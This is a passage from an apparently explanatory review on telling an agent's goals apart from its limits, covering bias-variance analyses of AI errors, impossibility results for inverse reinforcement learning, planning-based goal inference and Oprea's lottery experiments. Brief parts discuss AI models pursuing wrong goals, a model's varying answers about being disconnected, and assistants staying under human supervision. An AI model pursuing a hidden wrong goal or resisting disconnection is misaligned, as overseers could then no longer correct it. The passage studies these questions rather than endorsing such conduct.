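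In every setting, the variance share was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the variance share was much higher in the longer-reasoning group.

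Longer reasoning does not necessarily cause inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A model may write more on attempts where its answer is already uncertain, so length may be a sign of inconsistency. Averaging several answers, as described earlier, reduced the variance share much more reliably than a larger reasoning budget did.

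Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of their error due to variance was also lower on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although this trend was noisy. The variance share can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.04 to 0.03, the total error halves while the variance share rises from 50% to 75%.

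Hägele and colleagues suggest that when advanced AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But a high variance share is not evidence that a model has no goal. Their measure for programming shows why. They record which automatic checks each attempt passes. If a model passes a check with probability q, its average squared error on that check is 1 − q, which is the sum of

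squared bias (1 − q)² and variance q(1 − q).

The variance share therefore equals q. A model that passes a check nine times in ten has a variance share of 90%, and one that never passes has a share of zero. The model that usually passes is surely more likely to have passing as a goal.

An agent can also have a wrong goal when variance makes up a high share of its error. Suppose the correct setting of a dial is 0.37, and an agent always aims for 0.47 but its attempts have a standard deviation of 0.3. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so variance is 90% of its error. If we average 100 attempts, the variance falls to 0.0009 and its share to about 8%, and the wrong goal becomes obvious. Nor does a low share show that an agent has a goal, since a program that answers "B" to every question has no variance and no goal.

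An experiment by Hägele and colleagues supports this distinction. They trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably over many steps. Variance made up the highest share of error in the largest models because their bias was so small.

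The tests also gave wrong goals little opportunity to appear. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks closely matched the intended ones, and most of the tasks have a known correct answer. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied, because there was no agreed target for measuring bias. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, responded differently almost every time to a question about being disconnected. It may have no settled preference about disconnection, or it may have one and word its answers differently for other reasons.

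## Inferring goals from limited choices

An observer usually has to infer an agent's goal from its actions. If the agent has limits, any choice may reflect what it wants, what it failed to work out, or both. Suppose an agent sets the five-position dial to 0.5 every day. It may want 0.5 and choose perfectly, or want 0.37 and misjudge the distances. It may also want 0.9 but have a hand that always stops short. Watching it make the same choice for another year would not show which explanation is right.

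### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning task of recovering a reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can be impossible even if the observer knows the agent's policy, which is what it would do in every situation. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, limits and biases. A pair fits the agent if its planner turns its reward function into the agent's policy.

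Suppose a shopper always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The same construction works for any policy, because an observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The planner in the last row also fits every other reward function, since it ignores rewards.

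If we only want to predict behaviour, we don't need to choose between these explanations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful in practice. But someone buying the shopper a present does need to choose, because they should buy tea if the first row is right, coffee if the second is right, and either if the third is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever such a helper does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

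### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, and this takes only a short program. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
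2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A realistic account of a person needs much more information, because it has to specify every bias and its size. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

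A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the unrealistic pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann present the last step as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, both between and within cultures, so there is probably no short rule that turns behaviour into a realistic account. The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the single character "0", so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express the table's constructions briefly.

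Another result does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward function fit an agent's policy, then so do their opposites, where the opposite planner treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards. Reversing both takes only a few instructions, so the two explanations are about equally complex. One may be slightly shorter, but which one depends on the programming language. Accounting for running time does not help either, because some versions of the unrealistic pairs run almost as fast as the policy.

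### What else an observer can use

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as that someone who loses at chess was probably trying to win. An observer who makes this assumption can rule out the last two rows of the table.

However, a wrong assumption can make an observer confident in a wrong answer. If she assumes that one utility function explains all of an agent's choices, she will misread an agent that gives up consistency for a guaranteed result, as in the choice trilemma. She can measure some limits separately, but this also requires assumptions. For example, a memory test measures a person's memory only if the person is trying to remember.

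Evidence about how an agent reaches its choices can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think, based on his confidence, that he has them. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

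This fits the definition of an internal goal as an objective that the agent's decision process represents. Two programs can follow the same policy and represent different objectives, so the theorem does not show that the agent has no particular goal. But reading the code identifies the goal only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" does represent that probability. Identifying a person's goal this way is harder because brains have no such labels.

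An observer can also vary the conditions. Suppose an agent picks A when it has one second and B when it has ten. Assume that its goal is the same both times and that extra time never makes its choices worse. Then B is at least as good as A by the agent's goal, so the agent can't be one that prefers A but chooses something worse after more thought. Assuming a constant goal also rules out a reward function that favours A after one second and B after ten. The observer must also assume that the agent had a reason to switch, because an agent with no goal could behave the same way. Extra time does not always help, as the four-in-a-row players with 20 seconds per move showed.

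### Reading mistakes as preferences

Most methods assume that the agent usually does what is best for its goal and makes random errors. The most common model is the choice rule described earlier for an agent that pays for information, with equal default probabilities. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(βV(a)), where V(a) is its value, and a larger β means fewer errors. With two options, an observer who sees the agent choose A a fraction f of the time can solve for the difference in value:

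V(A) − V(B) = ln(f/(1 − f))/β.

If β is 1 and the agent picks A over B 73% of the time, A is worth 1 more than B under the model. The model handles occasional mistakes well, but it always assigns the highest value to the option the agent picks most often. If the agent mistakenly picks the worse of two options 90% of the time, the model assigns that option a value ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the better one.

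Limited planning causes errors of this kind. Suppose that at a junction, the left path leads to a reward of 1 after one step and the right path leads to a reward of 10 after three. Each run ends when the agent collects a reward. The agent prefers the larger reward, but it looks only two steps ahead, so it sees 1 on the left and nothing on the right, and always goes left.

An observer who assumes full planning and a β of 1 will wrongly conclude that the agent does not want the far reward, and seeing more left turns will make her more certain. Under those assumptions, an agent that valued the reward at 10 would go left only about once in 8,100 runs, while one that valued it at 0 would go left 73% of the time. A single left turn therefore favours a value of 0 by about 5,900 to 1, and 20 left turns favour it by more than 10⁷⁵ to 1.

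If she knew that the agent looked only two steps ahead, she would learn nothing from these choices about whether it wanted the far reward, because it would go left either way. But if she started it one step along the right path, where both rewards are two steps away, it would continue to the larger one.

An agent that plans perfectly but is very impatient would make the same choices. Suppose it multiplies a reward's value by 0.3 for each step of delay. At the junction, the far reward is worth 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 and the near one 0.3, so it goes left. One step along the right path, the far reward is worth 0.9 and the near one 0.09, so it continues. To tell the two agents apart, the observer can take away the near reward. The impatient agent will then go right at the junction, while the agent that looks two steps ahead finds no reward within its range and has no reason to prefer either side. Armstrong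 and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers an agent's preferences together with its short planning or impatience.

Inconsistent choices are not always errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to pick between two options she cannot compare. She may pick differently on different occasions, and an observer may mistake this for limited rationality. The paper also proves that an AI assistant learning from a boundedly rational person will remain under that person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

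### Agents that plan as they go

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) attributes an agent's errors to its planning rather than to random actions. The model agent searches for a plan until it has explored a randomly chosen number of states. It then follows its partial plan to a promising point and plans again from there. The observer, a program, maintains many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move.

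One task is a maze with locked doors, three gems, and keys that each work once. In one run, the agent takes a key, then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. At that point, the program switches its best guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. The noisy-choice model still rates the yellow gem as more likely, because it treats undoing a step as a plausible random error. In another run, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors and gets stuck, but the program still correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

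Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two programs based on noisy choice. That model requires working out good actions towards every possible goal from a huge number of states. One program sampled these states at random. The other was given the test runs in advance and concentrated on the states in them, which would be impossible in practice. The table shows the share of runs in which each method ranked the true goal first, a quarter and three quarters of the way through.

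| Task | Possible goals | Replanning model | Noisy choice | Noisy choice with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Maze with gems | 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

In the maze and server tasks, the ordinary noisy-choice program did no better than guessing, mainly because its calculations had not converged. Its result therefore reflects how much computation the model needs more than whether the model misreads mistakes. The program with advance knowledge is a better test of whether it misreads them. That program was less accurate than the replanning model early in three of the four tasks, but more accurate late in all four.

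The replanning model also had an advantage because the imperfect runs came from the same kind of agent. After seeing three quarters of each run by five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task. In a small pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal in ten maze runs. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of the replanning model and at 0.51 with those of noisy choice with advance knowledge. The replanning model therefore seems closer to how people interpret each other, though people and the model could make the same mistakes.

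None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. The programs selected from a short list of goals that an agent might try to achieve. The list did not include avoiding the gems, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had ruled out the opposite explanation by assumption.

### Recovering a model of the world

An observer who already knows the goal can use an agent's choices to learn about its surroundings. In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives its goal as an instruction. A goal can have up to n parts that the agent must complete in order. Its failure rate is at most δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent determine the probability P that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

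√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed. For example, an observer could tell a robot to press a red or a blue button and then try a faulty door 50 times. The robot succeeds with red if the door opens more than k times, and with blue otherwise. A competent robot presses red when k is low and blue when k is high, and the value of k where it switches shows roughly how often the door opens. If the door opens with probability P = 0.5, the observer can estimate P to within 0.1 from the choices of a perfect agent that can handle goals with 51 parts. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.5, the error is still at most 0.14.

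The agent must be able to pursue goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered accurate models on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers a model of the world from an agent's policy and goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from the policy and a model. An observer who has only the policy cannot use either method. For example, the simulated bird that kept returning to an empty corridor might have wanted worms and wrongly expected them there, or it might have known there were none and liked the corridor.

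The model that the theorem recovers also describes the real environment, not necessarily what the agent believes. To recover the agent's beliefs, an observer has to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to them. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan.

### Lotteries without risk

Economists have to separate goals from limits when they study people's attitudes to risk. In experiments, people typically value a 90% chance of $25 at less than its average payout of $22.50, but a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50. The pattern reverses for losses, so people seem to seek risk when a loss is likely and avoid it when a loss is unlikely. Economists call these four results the fourfold pattern. Along with loss aversion, they are central evidence for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice. Many economists interpret prospect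 theory as a theory of what people want.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns occur without risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes contained $25 each and ten were empty. In the lottery version, the participant would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Both versions require the same information, but an attitude to risk can't affect the value of a mirror. Anyone who wants more money and values this mirror at $19 is making a mistake.

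The main experiment had 184 online participants, out of 673 across all versions. Each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the order of the two sets chosen at random. For most tasks, they chose between the boxes and a series of fixed sums that rose by $1, and the point where they switched gave their valuation. Ten of the tasks involved gains or losses of $25 with probabilities from 10% to 90%. The other two measured loss aversion as the gain people required to accept an equal chance of losing $10 in one task and $15 in the other.

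The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. By Oprea's classification, 82% of participants showed the patterns in mirrors, and 59% showed them no more strongly in lotteries than in mirrors. Only 14% showed them in lotteries alone, as people would if the patterns came purely from their attitude to risk.

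A single shortcut could produce the whole fourfold pattern. Suppose someone moves every valuation a fifth of the way towards the middle of the range instead of working out the average. She values the two mirrors with gains at $4.50 and $20.50 instead of $2.50 and $22.50, and the two with losses at −$4.50 and −$20.50 instead of −$2.50 and −$22.50. If these were lotteries, an observer would conclude that she had four different attitudes to risk. Difficult arithmetic was not the main cause, because the results hardly changed when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, $20 instead of $25.

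### The dispute over confused participants

The patterns in mirrors could also have appeared because participants thought they were still valuing lotteries. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, report that 75% of Oprea's participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These people also ranked a plainly worse lottery above a better one five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. This comparison uses medians, as Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada.

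Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the median hides the remaining errors. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task that measured the patterns. About three quarters of their valuation errors went in that direction. Both sides can be right. If 60% of people value a mirror correctly, 30% value it $5 too low and 10% value it $5 too high, the median error is zero but the average valuation is $1 too low.

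Oprea also argues that the questions were a form of training. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and their error rate on the mirror questions had fallen by more than half by the last one. Only 10% consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries. People who made more errors on the questions also showed stronger patterns in lotteries, which suggests that many of the errors came from low effort, since confusion about mirrors should have affected only the mirrors. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was similarly strong among people who made no errors on the questions.

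These are good reasons to think that confusion does not explain everything and that some apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes, but they do not show that all such attitudes are mistakes. Oprea says he never claimed that people treat lotteries and mirrors alike. Banki and colleagues found that students, people with more technical education and people with better pay distinguished more clearly between the two. When Oprea gave students more training and five times the usual incentives, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

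The remaining 18% and 46% are rough estimates of how much of each pattern reflects what people want. If some students still confused mirrors with lotteries, the true shares are larger. If risk makes a problem harder to think about, as Oprea suggests it may, people make more mistakes with lotteries than with mirrors, and the true shares are smaller.
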